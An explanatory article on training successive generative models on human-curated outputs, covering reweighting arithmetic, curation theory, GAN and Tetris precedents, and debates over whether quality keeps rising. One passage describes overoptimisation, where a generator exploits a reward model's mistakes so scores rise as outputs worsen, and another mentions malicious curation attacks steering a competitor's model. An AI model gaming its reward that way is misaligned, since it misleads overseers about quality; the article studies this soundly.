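# Training successive generative models on human-approved outputs, and whether quality keeps improving

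## How the loop of generating, rating and retraining works

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples, such as stories, photographs or recordings of speech, and produces new ones of the same kind. Developers usually train it to imitate the examples, but imitation alone doesn't account for whether people will like the results. To account for this, developers can have people judge the model's outputs, train a new model on the approved ones, and repeat the process with the new model. Researchers disagree about whether quality keeps rising from one model to the next, and about why it stops rising when it does.

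In the steps below, G0 is the first model, or generator. Its successors, G1, G2 and so on, are numbered by how many rounds of rating and retraining led to them.

1. Developers train G0 on real data, meaning examples that people made.
2. G0 produces a batch of outputs.
3. People accept or reject each one.
4. Developers train a second model, the discriminator, to predict those verdicts for outputs that nobody has rated.
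5. G0 produces a much larger batch, and the discriminator filters it.
6. Developers train G1 on the combined accepted outputs.
7. G1 takes G0's place, and the next round starts at step 2.

Selecting outputs before training on them is called curation, whether people or a discriminator do the selecting. Members of the public already do some of this selecting when they use Midjourney, an image-generating service. It answers a request with four pictures, and the user picks one to enlarge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) points out that the dataset JourneyDB includes only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from the users' choices.

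### One run, with counts

Suppose, for illustration, that G0 writes 10,000 short stories, of which a careful, informed reader would call 1,000 strong and 9,000 weak. Hurried raters accept 1,000 stories, 550 of them strong and 450 weak. At two minutes a story, they spend more than 330 hours reading all 10,000. Reading a million more would take one person about 18 years of full-time work, so the proposal needs a discriminator.

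Suppose next that the discriminator reproduces the raters' habits exactly, mistakes included, which is more than any real one manages. It passes 100,000 of the million, 55,000 of them strong. G1 then trains on 101,000 stories, of which people have read 1,000. If G1 writes strong and weak stories in the same proportion as its training set, and every later round goes the same way, the shares move like this:

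| Generator | Strong stories | Stories that raters accept |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | 10% | 10% |
| G1 | 55% | 32.5% |
| G2 | 93% | 51.5% |
| G3 | 99% | 54.7% |

Each round multiplies the share of each kind of story by its acceptance rate divided by the average acceptance rate. For strong stories, this factor is 5.5 from G0 to G1 but only 1.07 from G2 to G3, because by then few weak stories remain to remove. The last column cannot exceed 55%, because these raters reject 45% of strong stories no matter how many they see.

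A generator's support is the set of outputs it produces with more than zero probability. In this arithmetic, G3 cannot write a kind of story outside G0's support, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. A real network copies its training data less exactly. It generalises, and so produces stories unlike any in its training set, but it also introduces errors. A good part of the disagreement about the loop is over which of these effects matters more.

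Ferbach and colleagues put the same mechanism in a more general form. In their model a person looks at K outputs and picks one, with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where the reward r(x) stands for how much people like output x. If K is very large, and the next generator can fit any distribution at all, then

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)) / Eₜ[exp(r)]

Here pₜ(x) is the probability that the generator of round t produces x, and the denominator is the average of exp(r) over that generator's outputs. This is the same reweighting as in the table, with exp(r) in place of the acceptance rate. A small K weakens the reweighting, because no output can become more than K times as frequent in one round. With a choice among four pictures, the limit is four times.

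### What the proposal leaves open

The instruction to train on the "combined" accepted outputs can mean the accepted outputs of all rounds so far, or the accepted outputs plus real data. Training each generation only on the latest accepted outputs is called replacement, and training it on those of every round is called accumulation. In the run above, replacement makes 93% of G2's stories strong. Accumulation with equal numbers from both rounds makes 74% strong, because half of the training set still comes from G0, so quality improves more slowly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) nevertheless lists cumulative datasets and mixing in real data among the remedies that researchers have proposed for loops that degrade.

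Ferbach and colleagues set the mix of reference data and curated outputs with a single number, λ. Training gives the reference data a weight of 1/(1+λ) and the curated outputs a weight of λ/(1+λ), so the reference data has a quarter of the weight when λ is 3 and none when λ is infinite. The reference data can be the original human-made examples or, if those are no longer available, outputs of G0. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) covers loops without curation and also allows any mix of real and generated examples.

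Developers must also decide whether to train each generation from scratch or continue training the previous one. The second option, fine-tuning, trains an existing model on a further, usually smaller, set of examples. It is the practical choice for language models, since 101,000 short stories are far less text than a large model needs to learn a language from scratch. A fine-tuned G1 also inherits what G0 had learned, including things that no accepted story contains. The retraining procedure in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* likewise starts from the previous model's parameters.

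Developers can freeze the discriminator after the first round, or refresh it by having people rate a sample of each new generator's outputs. Freezing saves the cost of the ratings, but a discriminator trained on G0's stories then has to score G3's, where its errors may be larger. The raters' preferences may also change. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* that most earlier work treated preferences as fixed. They instead model users whose taste shifts with the outputs they see. In that model, even a discriminator that starts out perfectly accurate goes out of date.

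Each round also requires a decision about how many outputs to generate. *Spend Wisely* (2025) describes each iteration as generation, selection by a reward model and further training, and notes that generating often costs more than training. The cost of a round therefore depends largely on the selection rate. In the run above, getting 100,000 accepted stories takes a million attempts from G0, about 308,000 from G1 and about 194,000 from G2.

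The choice with the widest consequences is probably whether to use the discriminator as a filter or as a reward. A filter only keeps or discards finished outputs, and the generator then learns from those that remain. A discriminator used as a reward, usually called a reward model, scores each output, and training adjusts the generator directly to raise the score. This direct adjustment can lead to overoptimisation, in which the generator drifts towards outputs that exploit the discriminator's mistakes, so the score rises while the outputs get worse.

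The usual way to limit it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The KL divergence of a new distribution p from an old one q is the sum, over every output x, of p(x) times the logarithm of p(x)/q(x). It is zero when the two distributions are identical. In the run above, using natural logarithms, the divergence from G0 is 0.63 for G1 and 2.25 for G3. It would be 2.30 for a generator that wrote only strong stories, in the same proportions as G0 writes them.

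Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method that uses the discriminator as a reward, maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. A large β keeps the generator close to that model. Ferbach and colleagues show that, in the limit of large K, t rounds of retraining on curated outputs alone give the same distribution as this method with β equal to 1/t. Ten rounds, for example, correspond to a β of 0.1. Filtering has no explicit penalty, but each further round has the same effect as lowering β, which lets the generator move further from the starting model.

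### Four things that "quality" can mean

Average rated quality is the score given by raters or the discriminator, measured in the run above by the acceptance rate. Average true quality is what careful, informed judgement would find, measured here by the share of strong stories. The two rise together in the table only because the raters, though hasty, prefer strong stories to weak ones. If they had accepted 60% of the weak stories with a striking first line, the loop would have multiplied those stories faster than the strong ones, and the acceptance rate would still have risen.

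A generator's average output can improve without its best obtainable output improving. Someone who asks G0 for ten stories has a 65% chance of getting at least one strong one, compared with more than 99.9% for G1. Someone who asks for a hundred will almost certainly get a strong story from either. The loop has made good stories easier to find, but this may not help a user who is willing to look through many.

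Finally, variety can fall while all the other measures rise. A generator that wrote the same excellent story every time would score very well on both average and best quality. Mild rater preferences are enough to reduce variety. If raters accept 55% of comedies and 50% of tragedies, an even split becomes 2.6 comedies to 1 tragedy after ten rounds of replacement. Training repeatedly on model outputs can also cause model collapse, in which sampling and fitting errors make models lose their rare outputs and, later, quality.

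### Generative adversarial networks and the early human-rated versions

The word "discriminator" comes from a different design, the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator and a discriminator train in alternation. The discriminator estimates the probability that each example it receives is real rather than generated, and the generator learns to produce outputs that score as real. If training succeeds, the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data, which is the best result possible in this design. No person rates the outputs. In the loop of rating and retraining, the discriminator instead predicts human approval, so a generated story can score higher than a real one.

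In *Improving image generative models with human interactions* (2017), Lampinen, So and colleagues started with a GAN that made small pictures of mountains and coasts. They trained a second model on ratings of 1,000 of its pictures, then added the predicted rating to the generator's training objective as a reward. They kept this rating model separate from the GAN's discriminator so that they could freeze it. The discriminator has to change along with the generator, so its estimates of approval would have drifted without new ratings to correct them.

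The ratings in this experiment were simulated from activity inside an image-recognition network or from the amount of a chosen colour. Predicted approval was a workable guide for most of these simulated raters. The spread of ratings among the starting pictures accounted for about half of the variation in how much the system gained, which fits the reweighting account, since selection depends on differences in ratings. The pictures often became less varied. Lampinen and colleagues also tried a second round on some of the models, after updating the rating model on old and new pictures together. Every model improved again, but by less than the first time, when the simulated raters responded to simple visual features, while many models got worse when the raters responded to the recognition network's final layer. It is unclear how far these results carry over to people. Lampinen and colleagues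 concede that pictures tuned to score as "magpie" would almost certainly look no more like magpies to a human.

*HumanGAN* (Fujii, Saito and colleagues, 2019) describes a speech experiment in which crowdworkers replaced the discriminator. The researchers used the workers' judgements directly instead of training a model to predict them. The generator produced features of a single Japanese vowel, reduced to two dimensions. For each output, workers heard two slightly altered versions and said which sounded more natural, and the training algorithm adjusted the generator in the direction they preferred. Naturalness ratings rose over four iterations, both for new outputs and for those used in training. Workers also accepted as human a wider range of sounds than the recordings of real speakers covered, and ordinary GAN training does not reward exploring that wider range. The experiment required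 2,000 human judgements for one vowel (100 outputs, with five comparisons each, over four iterations).

Celebi's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Iterative training with human rated images to improve GAN generated image aesthetics* (2022), is closer to the proposal, though it stops after one round and has no discriminator to extend the human ratings. Celebi and four design students marked 2,985 of 6,000 GAN-generated landscape images as pleasing, and Celebi then fine-tuned the GAN on 500, 1,000 or all 2,985 of them. Crowdworkers judged quality by choosing among images from different versions of the GAN, and variety was measured separately. Quality rose significantly with all three training sets, but variety fell when the set was small.

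Forum users were discussing the idea for language models by 2020. One discussion involved feeding approved question-and-answer pairs back into GPT-3's input rather than training the model on them. *Bootstrapping Language Models* (harsimony, 2022) described a four-step version for short stories in which selecting the good stories was optional.

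## The case that quality rises until raters can no longer tell outputs apart

harsimony listed the selection of good stories as an optional step, but expected very different results with and without it. Without selection, a model trains on stories about as good as those it already writes. It might improve a little, because the extra training specialises it in short stories, and it would probably get worse at unrelated tasks. With selection, the training set is better than the model's usual output, so the next model can be better too.

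For this to work, the model has to write good stories often enough to fill a training set, and the filter has to pick them out. A better model writes good stories more often, which makes the next round easier, so harsimony expected the gains to speed up at first. They would level off once the filter could no longer tell very good stories from extremely good ones. If people do the filtering, their ability to make that distinction sets the limit. harsimony was unsure of these conclusions, and thought the loop less likely than scaling (training larger models on more data) to produce a dangerous jump in ability.

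In the comments, another forum user, gwern, objected that the filter matters less than where new information comes from, and harsimony answered with examples from the board game Go. There the opponent can serve as the filter, since wins and losses separate good play from bad. A model that only faces random moves soon wins every game. After that, playing slightly better or worse doesn't change the results, so the model stops improving while still far below human level. An untrained model that only faces a superhuman opponent loses every game, and the results are just as uninformative. An opponent of similar strength, such as a copy of the model, avoids both problems. Similarly, people rating stories can stall the loop by being too hard to please as well as too easy. If they reject everything G0 writes, G1 has nothing to train on.

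### The effect of repeated accepting and rejecting

The reweighting rule from the run with strong and weak stories makes the argument easier to check. Let a(x) be the fixed probability that raters accept output x, and Eₜ[a] the average acceptance rate in round t. If each generator copies its training set exactly, then

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · a(x) / Eₜ[a]

Over t rounds, this formula multiplies G0's probability for x by a(x) t times. The divisions rescale every output equally, so

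pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x) · a(x)ᵗ

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Take a G0 whose stories are 90% poor, 9% good and 1% excellent, and raters who accept 10% of the poor stories, 50% of the good ones and 90% of the excellent ones. The formula gives these shares:

| Generator | Poor | Good | Excellent | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 14.4% |
| G1 | 62.5% | 31.3% | 6.25% | 27.5% |
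| G2 | 22.7% | 56.8% | 20.5% | 49.1% |
| G3 | 4.6% | 57.9% | 37.5% | 63.1% |
| G4 | 0.7% | 45.8% | 53.4% | 71.1% |
| G5 | 0.1% | 32.2% | 67.7% | 77.0% |

The share of excellent stories rises by about 5 percentage points in the first round, 14 in the second and 17 in the third, and by less in each round after that. This is the pattern harsimony expected, and the supply of good material does grow as the argument requires. Collecting 1,000 accepted excellent stories takes about 111,000 attempts from G0 but only 5,400 from G2. The share of good stories rises from 9% to 58% and then falls, because a category's share grows only while its acceptance rate is above the average, and the average passes the 50% rate for good stories between G2 and G3.

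The average acceptance rate itself changes by a simple rule:

Eₜ₊₁[a] = Eₜ[a²] / Eₜ[a] = Eₜ[a] + Varₜ[a] / Eₜ[a]

Here Var is the variance of acceptance rates across outputs. For G0 it is 0.0189, and dividing by 0.144 gives the first round's gain of 13.1 points. If every output has the same acceptance rate, even a low one, the variance is zero and so is the gain. The raters' overall strictness doesn't affect the shares. If they halved all three acceptance rates, the developers would have to generate twice as many stories, but every generator in the table would write the same mix.

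The factor a(x)ᵗ is also the chance that a story would pass t separate ratings in a row. Five rounds of the loop therefore produce the same mix of stories as generating everything from G0, having raters judge each story up to five times, and keeping only those that pass every time. Collecting 1,000 stories that pass all five ratings takes about 115,000 attempts from G0, whereas five rounds of retraining that each end with 1,000 accepted stories take about 15,600 in total. Without generalisation, neither procedure can produce a story that G0 could not.

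### Where the gains stop

Suppose the raters accept 90% of good stories as well as 90% of excellent ones. They still remove the poor stories, so the share of excellent stories rises from 1% to 5%, then 9%, then 9.9%. It can't pass 10%, because the shares of good and excellent stories now grow by the same factor, so there are always nine good stories for every excellent one. Even after a hundred rounds, a more discerning reader would still find excellent stories rare.

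Exact ties like this are probably uncommon, and in principle even a small difference adds up. If raters accept 90% of excellent stories and 88% of good ones, excellent stories eventually take over, but they need 98 rounds to become as common as good ones. A discriminator would also have trouble learning such a small difference. Someone comparing the two acceptance rates would need about 3,800 ratings of each kind of story for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Progress may therefore become too slow to notice well before raters lose all ability to tell outputs apart.

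If raters never make mistakes and apply a fixed pass mark, all of the gain comes in round one. In that case a(x) is always 0 or 1, and raising 0 or 1 to a higher power changes nothing. With a pass mark that excludes only poor stories, for example, G1 and every later generator write 90% good and 10% excellent stories. Quality rises for longer in the table because the raters are inconsistent, so each round gives them another chance to reject a weak story that got through before. Error-free raters could raise quality further by raising the pass mark, if they can tell good stories from excellent ones.

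### Choosing one output from several

Ferbach and colleagues prove similar results for users who pick one of K outputs instead of accepting or rejecting each one. In their model, a round multiplies the probability of output x by

H(x) = E[ K · exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + S) ]

where S is the sum of exp(r) over the K − 1 rival outputs that the user sees beside x. Apart from the K, the fraction is the chance that the user picks x. The K is there because x can appear in any of the K places.

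When K is large, S/K is close to the generator's average exp(r), which gives the large-K formula (the paper's Lemma 2.1). For the three kinds of story above, with exp(r) set to the old acceptance rates, one round of choosing among four stories raises the share of excellent ones from 1% to 2.8%, compared with 6.25% when K is very large.

The match with reinforcement learning from human feedback at β = 1/t follows from this lemma. Repeating the large-K step t times multiplies p₀(x) by exp(t · r(x)), apart from rescaling, and the best distribution under reinforcement learning from human feedback is proportional to p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β). Ferbach and colleagues call the connection surprising because the loop only fits the outputs that users chose, without using reward scores or the outputs they passed over. An accept/reject filter gives the same match without a large K if the logarithm of a(x) replaces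 the reward.

Lemma 2.2 gives a minimum for the gain in each round:

Eₜ₊₁[exp(r)] ≥ Eₜ[exp(r)] + ((K − 1)/K) · Varₜ[exp(r)] / exp(r\*)

Here r\* is the smallest upper bound on the reward of G0's outputs. As with acceptance rates, any difference in reward between outputs produces a gain, and larger differences guarantee a larger gain. The guarantee is conservative. In the example with a choice among four, it is 1.6 points, while the average of exp(r) actually rises by 5.9 points.

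The lemma also implies that the gains shrink toward zero. The average of exp(r) can't rise above exp(r\*), so the variances of all the rounds must have a finite sum, which means the variance per round approaches zero. Ferbach and colleagues also show that the average approaches exp(r\*). Whenever some of the K outputs are near the top of the range, users pick one of those at least as often as a random choice would, so the share of near-top outputs never falls. This is a precise version of the levelling-off that harsimony describes, in which users eventually have no reason to prefer one output to another.

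How long this takes depends on K and on how strongly users prefer one output to another. Wei and colleagues derive a minimum speed for the same choice rule. If rewards run from −1 to 1 and one output's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, choosing among four outputs reduces the odds of the lower-reward output relative to the other by at least 11% a round. With a very large K, the reduction is 39%.

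Theorem 2.1 shows that if G0 has a nonzero chance of producing outputs with the highest reward, r\*, later generators converge to producing only those outputs, in the same relative proportions as G0. This reward is the highest that G0 can reach, which may be well below the reward of the best output a person could make. If all of G0's outputs earned the same low reward, later generators would be identical to G0.

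Under this theorem, variety survives only where users are indifferent between outputs. If every output had a different reward, there would be a single best output, and the loop would approach a model that produced only that output. Ferbach and colleagues prevented this in an experiment on points in eight clusters, where the reward rose as a point came closer to the centre of one chosen cluster. They gave every point within a distance of 1 from that centre the same reward, so that the model would not shrink to a single point, and it settled on that cluster. In another version, with four equally good regions, the model kept all four and lost the rest. The variance of the reward fell to almost zero, while the points remained widely spread.

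This may be the strongest form of the optimistic case because it needs so little planning. Nobody has to write down what makes a picture good, or even intend to improve a model. Ferbach and colleagues expect later models to move towards users' preferences if users keep posting the pictures they like best and developers keep training on those pictures.

### Unlimited samples, perfect fitting and fixed tastes

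The proofs apply to an ideal loop in which each generator perfectly reproduces the distribution of chosen outputs, as though it had trained on an unlimited number of them, and the reward stays the same throughout.

A case with no ceiling on the reward shows how much the result depends on the first two assumptions. Suppose the rewards of G0's outputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Lemma 2.2 doesn't cover this case, because r\* doesn't exist, but the large-K formula still applies. Each round raises the average reward by exactly 1 and leaves the spread unchanged, so improvement never slows. After ten rounds, the average reward would be so high that G0 would reach it only about once in 10²³ attempts.

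No real batch contains such outputs. The best of 50,000 draws from a normal curve is usually a little over four standard deviations above the average. To keep improving at the same rate, each new generator would have to produce outputs better than any in its training set, and in the right proportions. A network that generalises well might do this to some extent, particularly if better outputs differ from good ones in a regular way. But the proofs assume that generators do this, so they can't be evidence for it.

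The same problem affects the milder case with a ceiling. A language model usually gives some tiny probability to almost any sequence of words, so a masterpiece may formally be within G0's support, and the loop would eventually find it and make it more common if samples were unlimited. But if each round draws a million samples, a story that G0 writes once in a trillion attempts will almost certainly never reach a rater, unless training on other stories happens to make that story more likely.

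Users' tastes may also drift towards whatever the generator currently produces, as in the model of Wei and colleagues. When training uses only curated outputs, the loop can then settle on any single output, with the generator producing nothing else and users' tastes matching it. An output takes over completely if it has a large enough head start both in how often the generator produces it and in how well it suits current tastes. The result depends on where the generator and its users started, so the loop no longer has a fixed "highest reward" to reach.

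Disagreement among raters does less damage to the theory. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, allow raters to differ from one another and to choose inconsistently. They still prove that the loop converges when it trains on curated outputs alone. They also find that the end result is unstable, so a slight change in the reward can lead to a very different final generator. The story example shows the same sensitivity. When raters accept good and excellent stories equally often, the share of excellent stories stops at 10%, but if they accept excellent ones two percentage points more often, that share approaches 100%.

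The reward in these proofs is whatever determines the choices, and it need not reflect honest judgement. Wei and Zhang design attacks in which a platform uses malicious choices to steer a competitor's model away from what that model's users want. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) is a theoretical analysis of several models retraining in a shared loop, where selection can make outcomes worse even when everyone chooses in good faith.

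### Experiments with a classifier as the judge

Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. Their judge was an image classifier with 92% accuracy, so these experiments test selection by a fixed score rather than by human ratings. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and the researchers kept 2,500, using the K-way choice rule. They then fine-tuned the model because training it from scratch would have taken about 20 hours each time.

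In one run, the reward was five times the probability that the classifier gave to "airplane". With this reward, in a choice between an image that the classifier is certain shows an airplane and one that it is certain does not, the odds favour the airplane by about 148 to 1. The average reward rose in every round, and after ten rounds the model produced almost nothing but airplanes, as Theorem 2.1 predicts. The model improved by the only standard used to select its outputs, but it did not become a better generator of photographs.

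The other run rewarded the classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its top-ranked class. This is closer to a general measure of quality, since a clear picture of a frog can score as well as a clear picture of a ship. Confidence rose over 20 rounds, but the shares of the ten classes became increasingly uneven. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so selection favoured those classes even though the reward didn't specify any class. Three independent runs gave similar results, while the shares stayed roughly even in a version that mixed in real photographs.

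The effect on image quality is harder to judge. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, got much worse in both runs that used only curated images. Ferbach and colleagues attribute most of this to the uneven class shares and some of it to poorer images. But precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, rose in both runs, and rose more when the reward was confidence. A typical image may therefore have become slightly more realistic, even though the images as a whole matched the original collection less well.

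## The case that selection brings out existing ability and then stops

A less hopeful view of the loop starts with gwern's objection to harsimony that the filter matters less than the source of new information. gwern compares Go with French. Everything about Go follows from its rules, so a program that can simulate the game can evaluate a move by playing on from it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searched through possible continuations and trained its network to predict the search results. gwern sees no real filter here, and no quality limit of the kind harsimony described, since bigger networks and more computing power keep producing stronger play. MuZero, a later program, starts without the rules, but it needs only enough outside data to learn them and can then train on its own.

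OpenAI made a small version of GPT-3 much better at French translation by fine-tuning it on translations from a large version. The genders of French nouns are arbitrary, so they can't all be deduced and have to be learned from examples. gwern argues that translations of simple sentences contain too little information to teach a model much French. The small model must have learned most of that French in its original training, and the new examples made clear which of many possible tasks it should do.

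The same explanation covers a model that answers a question 20 times and then trains on its most common answer. No outside evidence shows that an answer given 11 times out of 20 is right, but training on it still helps if common answers are usually right, because the model then gives them more consistently. Gwern calls this "a trick that only works once". A few more rounds may improve the results slightly, but if a French word never appeared in a model's training data, repeating the process won't teach it that word. Gwern concedes that how much hidden ability a given model has is a purely empirical question.

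Short stories are more like French than Go, because no simulator can determine whether a story is good. But unlike the French example, the loop includes people with knowledge that the model lacks. How far this weakens gwern's argument depends on how much information they can give the model by accepting and rejecting its outputs.

### How much information a rating carries

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most 1 bit of information, and less if one answer is easy to guess. If raters accept a fraction a of outputs, a verdict carries at most

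−a · log₂ a − (1 − a) · log₂(1 − a)

bits on average. At an acceptance rate of 10%, this is 0.47 bits. The 10,000 human verdicts in the run with strong and weak stories therefore carry at most 4,690 bits, about as much as a hundred words of plain text take up on a computer. The raters spent more than 330 hours reading, so they supplied about 14 bits an hour at best.

The raters' mistakes further reduce the information in each verdict. They accepted 55% of strong stories and 5% of weak ones, so a verdict gives only 0.11 bits about whether a story is strong. A discriminator can apply the raters' standard to a million more stories, but it can't add judgements the raters never made.

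Picking the best of several outputs carries more information per choice than accepting or rejecting a single output. In a 2025 essay, *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, gwern gives the example of a person who selects one output from 1,024, which adds at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A Midjourney user who picks one of four pictures adds at most 2. But selecting one output from 1,024 is a poor use of reading time, because judging each output separately could carry 480 bits at a 10% acceptance rate.

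Demonstrations and corrections can give a model much more information than raters who only accept or reject its stories. Gwern answered that even the untrained Go program in harsimony's example, which loses every game, could learn from its superhuman opponent's moves, because each game gives it about 80 examples of excellent play. A Go board has 361 points, so each move could carry around 8 bits.

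Whether verdicts are enough depends on what the model already knows. If a generator writes *le table* half of the time and *la table* the other half, one verdict from a French speaker shows which is correct. If it doesn't know the French for "squirrel" and guesses among 10,000 words, each rejection rules out only one, and finding the right word takes about 5,000 verdicts on average. A person who writes down *écureuil* supplies the same information, a little over 13 bits, in a few seconds.

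So ratings add new information, but slowly, and they are most useful for choosing between things the generator can already do. A few thousand bits could help a lot if the model already writes well and only needs to learn which of its ways of writing people want, but they would help little if it had to learn from scratch what makes a story good.

Counting bits also leaves out the value of computation. gwern's essay gives the example of chess games played by Stockfish, a superhuman chess program. Everything in these games follows from the rules, yet a language model can learn to play pretty good fast chess from them because Stockfish has already done the searching. Similarly, a model that trains on the best of n attempts can learn to do in one attempt what used to take it n.

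### How selection uses up variation

Suppose the quality of G0's outputs follows a normal curve and raters keep the better half. The next generator learns a new normal curve with the average and spread of the kept outputs, and the process repeats. The better half averages 0.80 standard deviations above the old average, but its spread is only 0.60 times as wide. Each later round therefore has less variation to work with and gains 0.60 times as much as the one before. The table gives these gains in units of G0's standard deviation and compares them with the gains when something restores the original spread before each round.

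| Round | Gain | Total | Gain with spread restored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 1.57 | 0.80 | 2.39 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 1.74 | 0.80 | 3.19 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 7.98 |

Unless something restores the spread, the total never passes 0.798 / (1 − 0.603), or about 2.01. G0 produces an output that good about once in 45 attempts, so the entire loop achieves roughly what a user could get by asking G0 for 45 stories and keeping the best. If raters keep only the top tenth, the limit rises to 2.98, which G0 reaches about once in 700 attempts.

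Refitting the curve loses outstanding outputs, unlike the perfect copying in the earlier normal-curve example. After the first round, outputs more than three standard deviations above G0's average make up 0.27% of what the raters kept, but only about 0.013% of what the new generator writes. If each generator copied the better half exactly, later gains would be 0.47, 0.38 and 0.32 of G0's standard deviations, and the total gain would have no limit. How soon the loop stalls therefore depends heavily on how well each generator reproduces its rarest and best training examples.

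Engineers run almost the same cycle on purpose in the cross-entropy method, a general procedure for finding good settings for a system. It draws many candidate settings from a distribution, tests them, keeps the best, fits a new distribution to those, and repeats. *Low-complexity modular policies*, which applies the method to the game Pac-Man, compares it to random guessing, except that the distribution moves towards the best candidates found so far instead of staying fixed. Grahl, Minner and Rothlauf develop a theory of a similar procedure in *An Analysis of Iterated Density Estimation and Sampling in the UMDAc Algorithm*.

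The distribution can narrow before it reaches good settings. Szita and Lőrincz (2006), in *Learning Tetris using the noisy cross-entropy method*, dealt with this by adding noise. Their Tetris program scored each possible move on 21 features of the board, such as the column heights and the number of holes, and the method searched for the best weight for each feature. In each iteration, it drew 100 sets of weights, played one game with each, fitted a new normal distribution to the ten best, and added noise by widening that distribution. Their best program, trained with noise that shrank over time, completed about 350,000 rows per game.

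They ran each version only once, because the experiments took a month in total. Thiery and Scherrer (2009), in *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross Entropy*, wrote a faster simulator and ran each version ten times. Without noise, the runs levelled off after about 20 iterations, at 100 to 3,000 rows per game. With constant noise, all ten runs eventually reached 100,000 to 200,000 rows. With shrinking noise, the results varied more, from 5,000 to 250,000 rows.

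Two other findings support gwern's view that the filter matters less than the source of information. When Thiery and Scherrer tested each set of weights over more games, selection became more accurate and the program reached its best level in fewer iterations, but that level was no higher. Better features made a far larger difference. The researchers took features from a successful hand-written program and added two new ones, and the noisy method then produced a program that completed about 35 million rows per game. The knowledge of Tetris in those features had not come from selection alone.

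Restoring variation is harder for stories than for Tetris programs. The Tetris method adds noise to 21 numbers, and slightly different numbers still give a program that plays Tetris, but random changes to a good story nearly always make it worse. The steady gain of 0.80 per round depends on new variation extending as far above the current average as below it, and a story generator would have to generalise well to produce such variation.

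### Sharpening a model with its own judgement

If much of the benefit comes from hidden ability, a model should be able to improve somewhat without raters. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this process sharpening. They accept that it can't create information the model lacks. They think it works because models are often better at recognising a good response than at producing one, so a model can select among its own responses and learn from the ones it selects.

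The simplest judge that Huang and colleagues consider is the probability the model gives to a complete response. This is easy to calculate for an existing response, but finding the most probable response can require an impossibly long search. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and choosing the most probable next token doesn't always lead to the most probable complete response. Huang and colleagues had seven models produce 50 responses to each question and return the most probable one. On a range of tasks, this often gave better results than always choosing the most probable next token. For some of the models and tasks, they also fine-tuned the model on the selected responses, and it kept a significant part of the benefit without having to produce 50 responses to each question.

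A small calculation shows why this can help and why it stops. With this judge as the reward, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β raises each response's original probability to the power 1 + 1/β, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a question has two possible responses, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and β is 1/3, so the power is 4. The probabilities become 99.6% and 0.4%. Accuracy rises from 80% to 99.6% if the likelier response is correct, and falls from 20% to 0.4% if it is wrong. Either way, almost no probability is left to shift to the likelier response, and the model has learned nothing that could correct that response if it is wrong.

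Huang and colleagues also prove that training on filtered responses works when the original model gives good responses enough probability, a condition they call coverage. Reinforcement learning can get around this condition if it deliberately explores unusual responses, but a loop that only imitates the outputs it has accepted doesn't explore in this way.

### Testing for new ability with pass@k

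One way to find out whether training creates ability or concentrates it is to give the model many attempts at each problem. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. A single attempt is now more likely to succeed, so average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%. But the model can no longer solve B even with many attempts, so average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

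In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. On a set of competition problems, the original model could also solve nearly everything that the trained model could.

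Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems to check whether lucky guesses explained such results, since a model with many attempts may reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. Of 25 hard school-level problems that the original model had answered correctly, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The researchers also made the trained model's outputs more random, but its pass@k still fell short of the original's. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

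Distillation, which fine-tunes a model on solutions written by a stronger one, instead raised pass@k well above the original model's for both small and large k. That fits gwern's account, because a stronger model is an outside source of information. Reinforcement learning still appeared to have plenty of existing ability left to concentrate, however, because the pass@1 of the models trained with it was more than 40 percentage points below the original model's pass@256.

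Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025), arguing that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. The two positions are closer than they appear, because Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could eventually take a model beyond its original abilities. The two groups disagree partly about whether a limit seen in ordinary training runs is a limit of the method.

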